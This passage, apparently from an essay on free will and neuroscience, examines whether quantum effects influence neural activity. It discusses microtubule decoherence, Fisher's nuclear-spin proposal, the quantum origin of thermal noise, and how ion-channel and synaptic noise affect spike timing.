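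The change in distance accounts for about seven of the eight or nine orders of magnitude in the first step, and it is hard to defend. An atomic nucleus measures a few millionths of a nanometre, but its position within a molecule is uncertain by a few thousandths of a nanometre. Two protein shapes that differ only by the width of a nucleus are therefore almost the same quantum state. A change of shape that affected how the protein works would have to move atoms much further, perhaps a tenth of a nanometre, for which the revised formula gives roughly 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹ seconds.

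In a similar check, Rosa and Faber's *Quantum Models of Mind* put distances like Tegmark's into the revised formula and obtained a decoherence time of about 10⁻¹⁰ seconds. A table in the paper lists 10⁻¹⁶ seconds for the same kind of interaction, so the exact figure is unreliable, but both times are far too short for Orch OR.

Rosa and Faber also answered a more basic objection from Hagan and colleagues, who had noticed that in Tegmark's formula coherence lasts longer as the temperature rises, although experiments show the opposite. They explain that the formula applies only when the quantum spread in a nearby ion's position is much smaller than the ion's distance from the microtubule. At body temperature the spread is about a hundredth of a nanometre and the distance is more than ten nanometres, so the formula applies. Very close to absolute zero the spread exceeds the distance, and a different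 formula applies, in which cooling prolongs coherence as it should.

Rosa and Faber conclude that Orch OR is incompatible with decoherence, but they still consider a quantum brain possible. They suggest that decoherence, rather than gravity, might end each superposition, and that a supply of energy might sustain coherence until then. The review *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness* finds no empirical support for long-lived coherence in microtubules at body temperature.

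### Anaesthetics and light in microtubules

Supporters of Orch OR look for evidence in anaesthesia, because they think anaesthetic gases cause unconsciousness by disrupting quantum effects in microtubules. In *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether epothilone B, a drug that binds to and stabilises microtubules, would interfere with an anaesthetic. They exposed eight male rats to 4 per cent isoflurane and timed how long each took to lose its righting reflex, the reflex by which a rat on its back rolls onto its feet. Each rat had three to six sessions before its first dose of epothilone B and eight to eleven after it. The researchers who timed the rats didn't know which injections contained the drug.

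After the drug, the rats took 69 seconds longer on average to lose the reflex, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 37 to 109 seconds. When Khan and colleagues left out eight outlying results, the interval fell to between 13 and 43 seconds.

The design has a serious weakness because the sessions with the drug always came last, and rats can build up tolerance to isoflurane. Four other rats that never received the drug also took 69 seconds longer in the later sessions of a longer series than in the earliest ones. Khan and colleagues estimate that tolerance explains at most about 40 seconds of the difference in the main group. But after the injection, the main group's times kept rising by about 4.5 seconds a day, the same rate as in a second series with the undrugged rats. A group that received only dummy injections on the same schedule would have made the result much easier to interpret.

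Later work may have strengthened the finding. *Quantum theories of consciousness*, a critical review, reports that another team broadly replicated it with different microtubule drugs, and *Conscious active inference II*, from the laboratory that did the rat study, cites an experiment in mice as confirmation. But even a secure result would show only that microtubules are involved in anaesthesia. They guide the transport of materials to synapses, so a drug that stabilises them could affect a neuron in many ways that don't involve superposition.

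Experiments on light test for quantum effects more directly. Tubulin contains tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light and re-emits some of it. In *Ultraviolet Superradiance from Mega-Networks of Tryptophan in Biological Architectures*, Babcock, Montes-Cabrera and colleagues (2024) calculated that more than 100,000 tryptophans in microtubule structures could act together to produce superradiance, in which a group of molecules emits light faster than the molecules would separately. *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* reports the accompanying measurements. In a salt solution at 25 °C, free tryptophan re-emitted 12.4 per cent of the photons it absorbed. The figure was 6.8 per cent for tryptophan in separate pairs of tubulin molecules and 17.6 per cent when the pairs had assembled into microtubules.

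The rise on assembly is what we would expect if the molecules acted together, and it suggests that some quantum effects survive in warm water. But tryptophan re-emits the light it absorbs within nanoseconds, millions of times faster than the 25 milliseconds that Hameroff proposes between moments of consciousness. The measurements also used purified protein under an ultraviolet lamp, so they don't show that neurons use the effect.

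In another experiment, researchers added anaesthetics to microtubules in solution. According to *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning*, energy travelled 6.6 nanometres between tryptophans without an anaesthetic, 5.6 nanometres with etomidate and 5.8 nanometres with isoflurane. A pair of tubulin molecules is about eight nanometres long, so even without an anaesthetic the energy didn't travel the length of one pair. A stronger test would check whether more potent anaesthetics reduce such signals more. *Quantum theories of consciousness* reports evidence of that pattern only from a computer model.

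### Fisher's nuclear spins

The physicist Matthew Fisher looked for something in the brain that would resist decoherence. Ions lose coherence quickly because their electric charge interacts strongly with their surroundings. The spin of an atomic nucleus, which makes it behave like a tiny magnet, interacts much more weakly. In *Quantum Cognition* (2015), Fisher proposed that the brain stores quantum information in the spins of phosphorus nuclei. Electric fields can disturb the spins of many other nuclei, but not those of phosphorus. *Spin quantum computing, spin quantum cognition* (2025) adds that neighbouring nuclear spins still affect them.

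In Fisher's mechanism, an enzyme produces phosphate ions whose nuclear spins are entangled, meaning that the spins share a single quantum state even after the ions separate. The phosphates combine with calcium to form clusters called Posner molecules, which may end up in different neurons. *Quantum effects in the brain* (2019) explains that the entanglement would correlate the chemical reactions of distant Posner molecules. In acidic conditions the molecules release their calcium, which causes a synapse to release the transmitter glutamate and makes the next neuron more likely to fire. Two neurons far apart would then tend to fire together.

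Tegmark's decoherence times are for the positions of charged particles, so they don't apply to the spins. Once the calcium is free, it decoheres as fast as any other ion. The link between the neurons would survive, because correlations between outcomes are in the diagonal of the density matrix, which decoherence leaves intact. This could matter for adequate determinism, because random events average out best when they are independent, and Fisher's mechanism would make some of them happen together.

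Several steps in the proposal are unconfirmed. As of 2019, nobody had established whether body fluids contain Posner molecules, and more recent work casts doubt on whether the molecules have the symmetry that Fisher's account of their spins requires.

Isotopes, forms of an element with different numbers of neutrons, offer a way to test it. Lithium, a treatment for bipolar disorder, might replace the calcium at the centre of a Posner molecule. The nuclei of lithium-6 and lithium-7 have spins of 1 and 3/2, so they should disturb the phosphorus spins differently. There is some evidence that the two isotopes have different effects on how rodents care for their young. *Isotope-specific lithium bioactivity* also describes it as established that they have different effects on how much calcium the mitochondria, or energy-producing compartments, of neurons can store. The cause could be quantum or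 classical, because lithium-7 is about a sixth heavier than lithium-6 and a difference in mass alone can alter chemical reactions. *Lithium isotope effects and magnetic interactions in flavin–ascorbyl radical pairs* examines another quantum mechanism, which involves pairs of molecules with unpaired electrons instead of Posner molecules.

Calcium allows a similar test. Fisher suggested that feeding mice and rats calcium-43, which has a spin of 7/2, might harm them. *Quantum theories of consciousness* reports that calcium isotopes made no significant difference to anaesthesia in mice. This result is mild evidence against a role for nuclear spins in anaesthesia, but the experiment didn't test for the correlated firing that Fisher predicted.

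None of these experiments measured a choice. Khan and colleagues timed the loss of a reflex, and the work on light used protein in solution. The lithium studies come closest, since a rat that cares for her young does one thing rather than another, but they compare average behaviour under two treatments. Even if nuclear spin explained the difference, it could shift behaviour in a regular way, as a change of dose does. To show that quantum chance affects choice, researchers would have to trace differences between decisions made under the same treatment to quantum events in the brain.

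## Whether the random motion of molecules has a quantum origin

Clarke's comparison of quantum uncertainty with thermal noise is reassuring only if thermal noise is free of quantum chance, as Yurchenko assumes. In the classical picture, every water molecule in the brain follows a definite path and each collision has only one possible result. The motion looks random because nobody can track it. Andreas Albrecht and Daniel Phillips, physicists at the University of California, Davis, think this picture is wrong because collisions turn quantum uncertainty into thermal noise almost at once.

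### How collisions magnify uncertainty

Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, model a gas or liquid as a collection of hard balls. Each ball has radius r, mass m and average speed v, and travels an average distance l between collisions. The result of a collision depends on the impact parameter b, the sideways distance between the paths of the two balls' centres. It is zero for a head-on collision.

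The uncertainty principle prevents b from being exact. If the spread in a ball's sideways position is a, the spread in its sideways momentum is at least ħ/(2a). In the time l/v before the next collision, this adds ħl/(2amv) to the spread in position. For two balls, the total uncertainty in b is

Δb = √2 × (a + ħl/(2amv))

A very small a makes the second term large, and a large a makes the first term large. The best compromise is a = √(ħl/(2mv)), which gives the smallest possible uncertainty:

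Δb = 2√(ħl/(mv))

Collisions then magnify this uncertainty. A ball that hits another slightly further to one side bounces off at a slightly different angle, and the angles differ by about 2Δb/r. By the time it has travelled a further distance l, it is off course by an extra 2lΔb/r. Each collision therefore multiplies the uncertainty by 1 + 2l/r, and after n collisions it is

Δbₙ = Δb × (1 + 2l/r)ⁿ

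Albrecht and Phillips define n_Q as the number of collisions after which Δbₙ equals r. The uncertainty is then as large as the ball's own radius, so quantum chance has a large say in which ball it hits next. Solving for n gives

n_Q = −log(Δb/r) / log(1 + 2l/r)

They worked this out for four systems.

| System | r | l | m | v | Δb | n_Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air (nitrogen) | 0.16 nm | 340 nm | 4.7 × 10⁻²⁶ kg | 360 m/s | 2.9 nm | −0.3 |
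| Water at body temperature | 0.30 nm | 0.54 nm | 3.0 × 10⁻²⁶ kg | 460 m/s | 0.13 nm | 0.6 |
| Billiards | 2.9 cm | 1 m | 0.16 kg | 1 m/s | 5.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ m | 8 |
| Bumper cars | 1 m | 2 m | 150 kg | 0.5 m/s | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ m | 25 |

For billiard balls, the initial uncertainty is much smaller than a proton, but each collision multiplies it by 70. It is about a nanometre after four collisions and about three centimetres after eight, though in a real game friction would normally stop a ball before it hit eight others. In air, the uncertainty is already 18 times the molecule's radius before the first collision. The formula breaks down when n_Q is below 1, but only because the uncertainty is then already large without collisions to magnify it.

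The figure for water needs checking, because molecules in a liquid are packed too closely for one to travel 0.54 nanometres between collisions. With a distance of 0.03 nanometres and a more realistic radius of 0.14 nanometres, n_Q rises to about 4, and four such collisions take about 3 × 10⁻¹³ seconds. The exact value of n_Q is unreliable because it depends on these inputs and because real water molecules attract one another, unlike hard balls. But on any reasonable inputs, quantum uncertainty grows to the size of a molecule within about a trillionth of a second. An ion channel that stays open for a millisecond is open about a billion times longer than that.

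### Whether thermal noise is quantum noise

In *Probability and Irreversibility in Modern Statistical Mechanics*, the philosopher of physics David Wallace (2021) similarly estimated that a gas molecule's wave packet spreads to about thirty times the molecule's diameter before its first collision. He assumed a molecule lighter than a hydrogen atom, and for nitrogen the figures in the table give about nine diameters. Either way, the molecule leaves the collision in a superposition of many directions. Wallace concludes that the classical account, in which a molecule's earlier path fixes the one direction in which it bounces off, is "wildly false" for real gases.

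Classical physics still predicts the behaviour of gases very well. According to Wallace, this is because the classical equation for how a probability distribution changes over time is almost the same as the quantum equation for how a quantum state changes. Classical theory therefore gets both the averages and the size of the fluctuations right, even though no molecule follows a classical path, so nobody can discover the origin of thermal noise by measuring how much of it there is.

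Decoherence doesn't restore the classical picture. Wallace points out that a molecule in a gas decoheres by colliding with others, so decoherence can't keep its wave packet narrow between collisions. In water, where molecules collide almost continuously, interference between a molecule's possible paths disappears very quickly, but each path keeps its probability.

Wallace also considers Brownian motion, the irregular jiggling of a small particle in a fluid. He models it as a heavy particle coupled to many small oscillators. In the classical version, anyone who knew the exact state of every oscillator could predict the particle's path. In the quantum version, Wallace starts the oscillators in a single, completely specified quantum state. The particle jiggles as much as in the classical version, even though nothing about the oscillators' initial state is unknown. He concludes that Brownian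 motion is a quantum-mechanically random process.

This result depends on the starting state. Wallace chose states of definite energy, in which the position of each oscillator is already spread out. Oscillators that started as narrow wave packets could push the particle along a much more predictable path, because simple oscillators don't magnify small differences. Colliding molecules do magnify them, so the estimates for gases and water are better evidence than the oscillator model.

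The idea is older than either paper. In a January 2022 note in *Origin of Probabilities*, Albrecht writes that what he and Phillips said about molecules repeats a line of work in statistical mechanics that goes back to 1959. He sees their contribution as extending that work to everyday uses of probability, such as tossing a coin.

Even if thermal noise has a quantum origin, it may still be determined. Oldofredi, Lazarovici and colleagues (2016), in *From the universe to subsystems*, show how Bohmian mechanics produces the usual quantum probabilities from deterministic laws. For the great majority of possible starting positions of the universe's particles, repeated experiments give results in the proportions that the Born rule predicts. They explain coin tosses in a classical universe in the same way. The initial state of the universe determines each result, and nearly all initial states lead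 to heads about half the time.

Physicists and philosophers who trace thermal randomness to quantum mechanics also disagree about how the chance arises. According to *Master equations for Wigner functions with spontaneous collapse* (2021), David Albert thinks the Schrödinger equation fails at random. Barbara Drossel thinks it fails because a system interacts with its environment. Wallace works within the many-worlds interpretation, where it never fails. *Ten reasons why a thermalized system cannot be described by a many-particle wave function* (2015) goes furthest, treating all quantum chance, including radioactive decay, as a collective effect of many particles at a finite temperature.

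The most important question for adequate determinism is whether different quantum events would have led to different thermal motion. Apparently they would, after about a trillionth of a second. This undermines the apparent reassurance of Clarke's comparison. On his figures, different quantum events might change about a hundred of the roughly 10¹⁴ possible transmitter releases in the cortex each second. But suppose that each release has a probability of 0.2 and that whether it happens depends only on heat. If the thermal motion depends on quantum chance, two runs from the same starting point would differ in about a third of those possible releases (2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32). The second premise of the argument for adequate determinism can still be true because it concerns only the direct effect of quantum indeterminacy, but the indirect effect, through heat, could be as large as thermal noise itself.

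### From water to a tossed coin

Albrecht and Phillips then try to follow this chance up to the scale of everyday life. Water molecules jostle the protein chains that form ion channels, so the number of open channels fluctuates. Neuroscientists argued in 2008 that such fluctuations could explain why the timing of a neuron's signals varies by about a millisecond. Someone who tosses a coin therefore releases and catches it slightly early or late, which changes how far it turns.

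Let v_h be the upward speed of the hand, v_f the extra speed that the flick gives the coin, d the coin's diameter and δt the timing error. Albrecht and Phillips estimate that an error at the release changes the flight time by δt × v_h/(v_h + v_f). A similar error at the catch makes the total √2 times as large. A coin struck at its edge makes f = 4v_f/(πd) turns per second, so the uncertainty in the number of turns is

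δN = √2 × f × δt × v_h/(v_h + v_f)

If both speeds are 5 metres per second, the diameter is 1 centimetre and the error is one millisecond, δN is about half a turn. That is enough to change heads to tails, so they conclude that the outcome depends completely on the timing of the neural signal and is "truly a quantum measurement".

Nobody tosses a coin the way these inputs imply. The coin would leave the hand at 10 metres per second, spinning at 637 turns per second, and would rise about 5 metres and turn about 1,300 times before it came down. It would also be much smaller than a US dime, which is 1.8 centimetres across.

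The statistician Persi Diaconis and his colleagues have measured real tosses. Science News reports that a toss typically lasts half a second, which means the coin leaves the hand at about 2.5 metres per second and rises about 30 centimetres. *Can one hear the fate of a coin* gives the spin rate they measured for half-dollars as 36 to 40 turns per second, and reports its own measurement of about 55 for quarters, based on the sound of the coin. The table applies Albrecht and Phillips's formulas to these figures, assuming the quarter also stays in the air for half a second.

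| | Albrecht and Phillips's coin | Half-dollar | Quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diameter | 1 cm | 3.1 cm | 2.4 cm |
| Turns per second | 637 | 38 | 55 |
| Height of toss | 5.1 m | 0.3 m | 0.3 m |
| Uncertainty from 1 ms of timing noise | 0.45 turns | 0.03 turns | 0.04 turns |

The effect is at least ten times smaller than Albrecht and Phillips calculated. An uncertainty of 0.03 or 0.04 turns would change which side lands up in roughly one toss in fifteen. Physics World's *The quantum coin toss* (2013) repeats their figure of about a millisecond for half a revolution, but the measured coins take 9 to 14 milliseconds.

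Most of the randomness in a toss must come from somewhere else. Texas Public Radio's *The Not So Random Coin Toss* (2004) attributes it to differences in height, speed and the angle of the catch. A half-dollar turns about 19 times in half a second, so a flight 2.6 per cent longer, which requires less than two centimetres of extra height, adds half a turn. Noise in nerves and muscles may cause some of this variation and may itself have a quantum origin. But grip and posture also matter, and they may have been settled well before the toss. Albrecht and Phillips admit that they probably left out significant factors and offer the example only as a plausibility argument.

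Diaconis also had engineers build a machine for tightly controlled tosses. Its coin lands the same way each time, even though quantum uncertainty affects every molecular collision in the air around it. The collisions are too numerous and too weak for their differences to turn the coin over. Molecular motion can therefore be thoroughly undetermined and still have no noticeable effect on a larger object, which limits what we can infer from the estimate for air.

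Albrecht and Phillips make the much stronger claim that every successful use of probability to describe physical randomness has a quantum origin. One counterexample would refute this, and the physicist Sean Carroll suggested a bet on the millionth digit of π. Mathematics determines the digit, but a gambler who hasn't looked it up would sensibly give each possibility a one in ten chance. Albrecht and Phillips reply that the bet is fair only because someone chose the millionth digit without regard to its value, and that the choice came from noisy neurons or from something like a roulette wheel. But choosing which digit to bet on in a completely determined way that is unrelated to the digits of π, such as from a date of birth, would make the bet just as fair.

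The philosopher David Papineau told Physics World that Albrecht and Phillips were probably right, but that this wasn't very surprising, since Geiger counters already show that small random events often have large effects. But a Geiger counter is built to amplify single events, and whether ordinary objects do too has to be checked case by case.

The failure of the coin example doesn't affect the estimate for water, which comes earlier in the chain and has support from Wallace's work, or the evidence that the timing of neural signals varies by about a millisecond. The step between them, from water to the ion channel, matters more for the brain, and Albrecht and Phillips don't calculate it. Recordings show single channels opening and closing irregularly even at constant voltage. A channel could in principle respond only to the average of many impacts, like the machine-tossed coin, but it is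 hard to see how a protein in constant contact with water could behave this irregularly without being sensitive to the details of the collisions.

### Weber's objection

In *Indeterminism in Neurobiology*, the philosopher Marcel Weber (2005) accepts that single molecular events can determine what a neuron does, since experiments on cultured cells have shown that the opening of one channel can trigger a spike. But he argues that this doesn't make the brain indeterministic. To show that it is, one must also show that the molecular event was undetermined, and irregular behaviour isn't enough to establish that.

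Ion channels are his main example. In recordings from single channels, a closed channel has a fixed probability of opening in the next moment and an open one has a fixed probability of closing, regardless of what the channel did earlier. Markov models, in which future probabilities depend only on the present state, fit these recordings well.

But deterministic models fit the recordings too. In these models, a number representing the protein's shape changes according to a fixed rule. The current through the channel depends non-linearly on the shape, and the shape responds to the current after a delay. For some settings the model is chaotic, and the simulated channel opens and closes as erratically as a real one. Weber reports that statistical analyses of the simulations agree well with the recordings. He concludes that we can't tell from the evidence which of the two kinds of model is right.

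This is a good reply to anyone who treats irregularity as proof of quantum chance. *Quantum information theoretic approach to the mind-brain problem*, for instance, describes the random opening and closing of a channel as quantum behaviour that thousands of cortical neurons near their threshold may amplify every millisecond. The channel's behaviour may be quantum, but its irregularity doesn't prove that.

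Weber also thinks the prospects for indeterminism in the brain are "not so good", but his case for this is weaker. He notes that neuroscientists have never needed quantum mechanics to explain how channels open or how transmitter moves, and that physicists usually treat Brownian motion as deterministic. But if Wallace is right, a classical treatment works because it gives the correct averages, so its success doesn't show that the individual motions are determined. Weber also writes that without quantum coherence, large biological molecules behave classically, "that is, deterministically". However, chance can survive the loss of coherence, as it does in a Geiger counter.

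Weber acknowledges another limitation of the deterministic models, which is that they aren't based on the chemistry or structure of real channels. They show that a deterministic mechanism could produce the recordings, but Weber notes that a working channel interacts with millions of water and other molecules at any time. He takes this as a reason to doubt that quantum effects matter, whereas on Albrecht and Phillips's estimate these interactions introduce quantum chance.

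### When deterministic and chance models look the same

Better recordings might not settle the matter either. In *Are Deterministic Descriptions And Indeterministic Descriptions Observationally Equivalent?*, Werndl (2009) proves several general results about when a deterministic model and a chance model are observationally equivalent, meaning that they give the same probabilities for every sequence of observations. As with the four-state toy system, this is possible because an observer can't tell some of the detailed states apart.

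One of her examples, the baker's system, follows a point in a square with sides of length 1. Each step stretches the square to twice its width and half its height, like dough, then cuts it down the middle and puts the right half on top of the left. This doubles the point's horizontal position, x, and subtracts 1 if the result is 1 or more. Suppose an observer can see only whether the point is in the left or the right half. If x starts at 0.7854, it goes to 0.5708, 0.1416, 0.2832 and 0.5664, and the observer sees right, right, left, left, right. If the starting point is random, the observations have exactly the same probabilities as tosses of a fair coin. But the rule involves no chance, and the binary digits of the starting x determine the whole sequence.

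Werndl shows that every chance process of the kind she considers has a deterministic equivalent. Her general method treats a complete list of past and future outcomes as the system's state and moves one place along the list at each step. She calls this a "cheat" because the state already contains every outcome. But some standard models in physics are deterministic and random-looking without this method. Mathematicians have proved that certain systems of colliding hard balls can produce sequences as random as repeated throws of a die. Albrecht and Phillips also use a hard-ball model, so the collisions that magnify quantum uncertainty could also make water look random in an entirely classical world.

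The equivalence is limited because a series of independent throws can't imitate a deterministic system at every level of precision. In a deterministic system, the present state constrains the next one, and sufficiently precise observation reveals this. But for strongly chaotic systems such as the baker's, Werndl proves that there is a suitable Markov process at every level of precision. Biophysicists use processes of this general type to model ion channels. The results above are for time that advances in steps, whereas a channel can open at any moment. *On the Observational Equivalence of Continuous-Time Deterministic and Indeterministic Descriptions* (2013) obtains similar results for continuous time.

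Suppes thought the two descriptions were equally good in such cases. The philosopher John Winnie preferred the deterministic one, because a more precise instrument might always show that a particular chance model was too coarse. Werndl rejects both views. She argues that if the process really involves chance, the chance description is better even if nobody can observe the difference. In her view, a theory of fundamental physics can give a reason to think that the process involves chance.

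This seems right, and it means the dispute about channels depends more on the physics of water than on recordings. If standard quantum mechanics is correct and the estimates for molecular collisions are roughly right, a chance model is the better description of a channel that heat opens and shuts. If Bohm's theory is correct, a deterministic description exists, but it involves the exact positions of particles in the surrounding water as well as the shape of the protein.

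### What is still unknown

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson also asks whether the apparent randomness of sodium channels comes from quantum mechanics, and if so how, or whether it only reflects ignorance of classical details. He reports that Balaguer put the question to several neuroscientists, who answered that nobody knows or that it was outside their field. Sebastian Seung called it more of a physics question. Christof Koch said that nobody yet knew how much of the randomness in neurons came from magnified quantum fluctuations and how much from classical physics and "statistical fluctuations in the underlying molecules".

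Koch treats these as two separate sources. The estimates for water suggest that they largely overlap, because the statistical fluctuations of the molecules are magnified quantum fluctuations, so physics at least partly answers his question. But nobody has used a realistic model of a channel to see when a quantum difference in the water makes the channel open differently.

Aaronson is more interested in what happens after that. He imagines changing the energy of a single photon that reaches someone's brain. An electron absorbs it, a few molecules near a sodium channel move slightly differently, the channel opens, and the neuron fires when it otherwise wouldn't have. He considers it an empirical question whether such a chain is plausible, and wants to know whether the change would take seconds, hours or days to affect activity across the brain. The first stage, in the water, takes about a trillionth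 of a second. If the rest takes hours, the change comes far too late to affect a decision made in half a second.

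## When molecular noise changes whether a neuron fires

The fourth premise of the argument for adequate determinism is that the irregular behaviour of molecules, whatever its origin, cancels out before it affects a neuron. The size and shape of a neuron's spikes seem to fit this premise. The neuroscientist Christof Koch calls spikes "macroscopic, continuous and deterministic" and the currents through single ion channels "microscopic, binary, and stochastic" (random). Vervoort and Blusiewicz (2020), who quote him in *Free will and (in)determinism in the brain*, explain that many thousands of these currents combine to make one spike. That is why a neuron's spikes all have much the same size and shape. But whether and when a spike occurs can depend on far fewer channels, because the cell reaches its threshold while most of its sodium channels are still shut.

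### The averaging rule

Suppose a patch of membrane contains N channels of the same kind, and each is open with probability p, independently of the others. On average Np channels are open, and the standard deviation of that number is √(Np(1 − p)). Dividing the standard deviation by the average gives the relative fluctuation:

√((1 − p)/(Np))

If each channel has a 0.1 probability of being open and there are 10,000 channels, about 1,000 are open at any moment, give or take 30, so the fluctuation is 3 per cent. With 100 channels, about 10 are open, give or take 3, and the fluctuation is 30 per cent. To make the fluctuation ten times smaller, the membrane needs a hundred times as many channels.

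Even when a neuron has many channels, the current fluctuates by a large percentage if few of them are open. If each of 10,000 channels has a probability of only 0.001 of being open, 10 are open on average, and that number typically fluctuates by 32 per cent. Near the resting voltage, nearly all sodium channels are shut. White, Rubinstein and Kay (2000), in their review *Channel noise in neurons*, give this as one reason why the random opening of channels has surprisingly large effects. Simulations have repeatedly shown that the noise matters even with more than 10,000 channels. Most people who model neurons have assumed that they can ignore it, because a whole mammalian neuron conducts roughly a hundred to ten thousand times as much current as a single channel.

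Another reason is that channels in a working neuron aren't independent, because they all respond to the same voltage. The positive feedback that produces a spike also amplifies small random excesses of open sodium channels. The averaging rule is accurate when an experimenter holds the voltage fixed, but it can badly understate the effect of noise in a cell that is close to its threshold.

### Thresholds and single channels

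In 1939 the physiologist Charles Pecher showed that as a pulse of current gets stronger, the probability that it triggers a spike in a nerve fibre rises gradually from 0 to 1 over a narrow range of strengths. If channel noise averaged out completely, a neuron would instead have an exact threshold, and a pulse would always trigger a spike above it and never below it. In recordings from a frog's sciatic nerve that White and colleagues reproduce, identical pulses two seconds apart sometimes trigger a spike and sometimes don't. Fred Sigworth later showed experimentally that channel noise is large enough to explain this variation. In theory, the range of strengths where the outcome is uncertain narrows in proportion to the square root of the number of sodium channels, as the averaging rule suggests.

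Channel noise can even make a membrane fire without a stimulus. The standard equations for the spike, published by Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley in 1952, treat the current as smooth and predict that a resting membrane does not fire. When modellers replace the smooth current with channels that open at random, patches with more than 20,000 sodium channels still do not fire, but smaller patches fire spontaneously.

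The opening of a single channel can make a very small neuron fire. In 1989 the physiologists Joseph Lynch and Peter Barry reported that single-channel openings triggered spikes in isolated rat olfactory receptor neurons, the cells in the nose that detect smells. These cells have an electrical resistance of about 40 billion ohms. By Ohm's law, a steady current of one picoampere through that resistance shifts the voltage by 40 millivolts, which is at least twice the usual distance from rest to threshold. The channel has to stay open long enough for the current to charge the membrane. In a cell with a surface of 200 square micrometres, one picoampere takes about 20 milliseconds to raise the voltage by 10 millivolts. In 1994 Staffan Johansson and Peter Århem found that single-channel currents also trigger spikes in small cultured neurons from the rat hippocampus, a part of the brain involved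 in memory.

These experiments show that a change in one molecule can make a neuron fire. They don't show that this is common in the cortex, where many neurons are much larger. Mainen and Sejnowski (1995), in *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons*, recorded from rat cortical cells with an average resistance of 222 million ohms. In such a cell, a current of one picoampere shifts the voltage by about 0.2 millivolts at most, so it could change whether the cell fires only if the cell was already that close to firing.

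### Thin axons

Even a large neuron can have very thin output fibres. Many local connections in the cortex run through axon branches that average 0.3 micrometres across. It is hard to record from inside fibres this thin, so Faisal and Laughlin (2007) simulated them in *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons*. Every trial had the same stimulus and starting conditions, and only the random opening and closing of the channels differed.

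The electrical resistance of such a thin axon is close to that of a single open channel, so a few open sodium channels can change its voltage greatly. An axon 0.2 micrometres across fired about once a second without any stimulus. These spontaneous spikes become exponentially more frequent in thinner axons, and below about 0.1 micrometres they make the axon useless for communication. The thinnest axons anatomists have found in animals are about 0.1 micrometres across.

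The noise also affected when spikes arrived. In the 0.2-micrometre axon, the standard deviation of spike timing was 0.38 milliseconds where the spikes began and about 0.6 milliseconds after they had travelled 2 millimetres. If the variation added during travel was independent of the variation at the start, it had a standard deviation of about 0.46 milliseconds. Most of it came from small random changes in speed, but occasionally a spike jumped several hundred micrometres ahead to a stretch of axon where several sodium channels happened to be open already.

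Yet fewer than 1 per cent of spikes failed to reach the end, even in the thinnest axons. Once a spike is under way, each sodium channel it reaches is more likely than not to open, and the spike fails only if many of them stay shut at once. If 20 channels each had an even chance of staying shut, all 20 would stay shut about once in a million times. Averaging across channels therefore almost guarantees that a spike gets through, but it doesn't fix when the spike arrives or prevent extra spikes.

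The detailed figures for the 0.2-micrometre axon come from a model with squid channels at about 6 °C. A model of a rodent's cortical axon at body temperature showed the same kinds of disturbance. So did versions with 50 per cent more or fewer channels, unless the axon became too noisy to use or stopped producing spikes. Across the models, timing errors ranged from about 0.1 to 1 millisecond over distances of millimetres. In recordings from much thicker, insulated axons in cats and frogs, the error was about 0.01 milliseconds. Faisal and Laughlin also found that simulated axons more than 0.5 micrometres across were reliable. The size of the effect in living cortical axons is still a prediction, but it doesn't depend on fine details of the model.

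### Synapses that sometimes fail

Averaging reduces noise least at a single release site, the spot on a synapse where a vesicle either opens or fails to open. White and colleagues note that synaptic noise, which includes these random failures, probably limits neurons' reliability more than channel noise does in many circumstances.

Beck and Eccles relied on measurements in which a spike released transmitter at a synapse with a probability of only 0.16 to 0.30. But one cortical cell often contacts another at several places, and the connection fails completely only if every release site fails. If four sites each have a release probability of 0.3, the probability that all four fail is 0.7⁴, or about 24 per cent. *Strong and reliable synaptic communication between pyramidal neurons* reports a failure rate of 25 per cent for connections between pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the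 cortex, in layers 2 and 3 in mice. In tissue that surgeons had removed from the human temporal lobe, the same study found that the connections were three times as strong and the failure rate was 0 per cent.

A connection that almost never fails can still be noisy, because the averaging rule applies to release sites too. A connection with 13 sites, each with a release probability of 0.3, fails completely less than 1 per cent of the time, but the number of packets it releases typically varies by about 42 per cent of its average. A connection with four sites at 0.7 each is about as unlikely to fail, and its variation is about 33 per cent. Packets also differ in how much transmitter they contain and how close to the receptors they open, which makes the next cell's response more variable.

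Experimenters have often bathed brain slices in more calcium than the living brain contains. Extra calcium makes release more likely, so these experiments could make synapses look too reliable. But Leipzig University's *Synapses in the cerebral cortex are more reliable* (2025) reports that cortical synapses transmitted very reliably even at low calcium concentrations, whereas synapses in the rear part of the brain did not. The older figures of 0.16 to 0.30 are therefore a poor guide to the cortex as a whole. However, synapses in both mouse and human cortex differ widely in how variable they are, even when they connect the same types of cell, so transmission at some of them probably depends a good deal on chance.

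### How repeatable spikes are

The best evidence that noise averages out within a neuron comes from Mainen and Sejnowski's experiment. They injected the same current about 25 times into single neurons in slices of rat cortex to see whether the spikes came at the same moments. They blocked the main excitatory and inhibitory receptors with drugs so that signals from other cells wouldn't interfere.

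With a constant current lasting 0.9 seconds, the neurons produced a fairly stable number of spikes, but the timing drifted. The standard deviation of the spike times grew from about 0.6 milliseconds for the first spike to about 31 milliseconds for the last. Mainen and Sejnowski then added rapid fluctuations to the current, similar to those a neuron receives from its synapses, and repeated them exactly in each trial. The spikes now lined up across trials from beginning to end. In the most reliable set of trials from each of ten cells, nearly all the spikes fell into clusters with a standard deviation of less than a millisecond.

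The difference depends on how steeply the voltage approaches the threshold. If noise shifts the voltage by δV and the voltage is rising at a rate s, the time at which it crosses the threshold shifts by roughly

δt ≈ δV/s

Noise of 0.2 millivolts makes a voltage rising at 1 millivolt per millisecond cross the threshold 0.2 milliseconds early or late. If the voltage rises at only 0.02 millivolts per millisecond, the error is 10 milliseconds. Under a constant current, the voltage approaches the threshold slowly, and *Reliability of spike timing is a general property of spiking model neurons* (2003) explains that the small errors in successive intervals between spikes add up. At 14 spikes a second, the rate in one of Mainen and Sejnowski's examples, independent errors of about 9 milliseconds per interval would be enough to produce the final spread of 31 milliseconds. When the current fluctuates,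 each steep rise resets the timing, so the errors don't accumulate. As expected, precision fell when Mainen and Sejnowski made the fluctuations slower.

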